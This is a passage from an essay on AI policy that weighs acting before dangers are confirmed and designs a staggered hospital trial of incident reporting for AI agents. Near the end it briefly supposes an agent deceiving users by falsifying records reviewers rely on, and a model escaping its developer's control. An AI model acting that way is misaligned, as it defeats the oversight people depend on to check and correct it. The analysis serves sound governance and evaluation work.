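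The two papers overlap more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for policies that would generate evidence, including registers of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues would support much of this. It is harder to decide how much evidence a government should require before it imposes a costly restriction.

Whether to act before a danger is confirmed depends on the cost of the measure as well as the size of the danger. Suppose a danger, if real, causes $100 million of harm a year, and studying it takes two years. A reporting rule that prevented the harm would cost $10 million a year. Adopting the rule now would cost $20 million over the two years, after which it could be dropped if the danger proved imaginary. Waiting would cost $200 million if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. Acting first therefore has the lower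 expected cost if the danger has more than a 10% chance of being real. For a ban costing $80 million a year, the chance would have to exceed 80%.

This calculation assumes that the measure works, that it does not interfere with the study, and that governments drop measures they no longer need. If the harm were permanent, waiting would be more dangerous than the example suggests. Still, the calculation explains why the same person can reasonably support incident reporting on little evidence and demand much more before supporting a ban. The history of tobacco shows that companies can abuse a call for evidence, but it does not show that every such call is dishonest.

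According to the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, governments need evidence to make good rules, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to act. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and that UN Secretary-General Guterres urged leaders to act without delay.

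New York's hiring law illustrates the delay. The city passed it a year before ChatGPT came out, and the Comptroller published the audit of the law's enforcement three years after. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, the development blogger olihanney similarly complains that results from trials of AI in poorer countries may appear years after the tools they tested are out of date. He would still run such trials, but thinks economists should spend more time on scenarios and models of whole economies, because a finance minister can't learn from a trial how AI will change the country's job market.

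Evaluators can reduce the delay by studying institutions instead of particular models. Finding that most complaints never reach the right office would be useful whatever software employers were using. Evaluators can also collect data before a rule takes effect and set the date of a decision in advance, though neither step helps with a danger that appears without warning.

### A staggered trial of incident reporting

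Incident reporting is well suited to a trial because many organisations could take part and a government could easily reverse it. A regulator might begin with 240 hospitals that let AI agents update records, order tests or send messages to patients. An incident would be any case where an agent acted without permission, exposed private data or gave seriously wrong information, even if nobody was hurt.

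For the first six months, the regulator would only collect data. It would then choose 120 of the 240 hospitals by lot. Managers there would have to report every incident within three days, agree on a remedy with the regulator, and show a month later that it worked. The other 120 would follow existing law for another year and start reporting every incident only if the results justified it. All 240 would still have to report anything that had seriously harmed a patient.

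The number of reports would be a bad measure of success. Suppose reporting hospitals have 120 incidents and report 90, while the others have 150 and report 30. The reporting hospitals are safer, but would look three times as dangerous if judged by the number of reports. Independent reviewers would therefore examine 1,000 randomly chosen agent tasks from each hospital during the comparison year, without knowing which group the hospital was in. At two minutes per task, this would take 8,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people.

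The evaluators would also stage two harmless incidents in each reporting hospital, with its directors' consent. For example, an agent might send an invented patient's record to the wrong department. The share of these incidents that staff reported would show whether the reporting system worked, much as the Comptroller's test calls did in New York.

Suppose the reviewers find an average of 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks in hospitals without the new duty, with a standard deviation of 5 between hospitals. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would then be about 13% of the average. If reporting reduced incidents by 20%, the trial would have nearly a nine in ten chance of detecting the reduction. The regulator would publish the following rule before the draw.

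| Result after the comparison year | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Staff reported fewer than 60% of staged incidents | Repair the reporting system and continue the comparison for six months |
| Staff reported at least 60%, and incidents were lower by 13% or more | Extend the duty to the other 120 hospitals, then try it in banks |
| Staff reported at least 60%, and incidents were lower by 7 to 13% | Continue the comparison for six months, because a 20% reduction is still possible |
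| Staff reported at least 60%, and incidents were lower by less than 7%, or higher | Drop the duty |

The regulator would be allowed to extend the comparison only once, because otherwise it might keep extending it until chance produced the answer it wanted. It should also publish the hours staff spent on reports, since a small reduction in minor incidents might not be worth taking nurses away from patients.

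The trial would probably understate the benefits. If one hospital's report revealed a fault in widely used software, the regulator would have to warn everyone, including the comparison hospitals, even if that weakened the trial. The difference between the groups would therefore measure what reporting does for the hospital that reports and leave out what other hospitals learn from it.

### The catastrophes that such a trial would miss

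The hospital trial could provide almost no evidence about very rare catastrophes. If none of the 240 hospitals had one in 18 months, that would be 360 hospital-years without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the yearly risk could still be as high as 0.8% per hospital, or about 40 catastrophes a year in a country with 5,000 hospitals.

Even that calculation assumes that hospitals fail independently. If 200 of them used the same model, a hidden flaw could make it fail in all 200 on the same day. The trial would then have observed one model for 18 months, not 200 separate systems. An agent capable of deceiving its users might also have falsified the records that reviewers would rely on.

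The trial could not test for other dangers that would arise outside the hospitals, such as a model escaping its developer's control during training, terrorists using one to design a pathogen, or a government secretly training a system it had promised not to build. A high rate of honest reporting in hospitals would also be poor evidence that states would report honestly under a treaty. Hospital staff who report an agent's mistake may be embarrassed, but a government that reports its own secret project gives up an advantage over its rivals.
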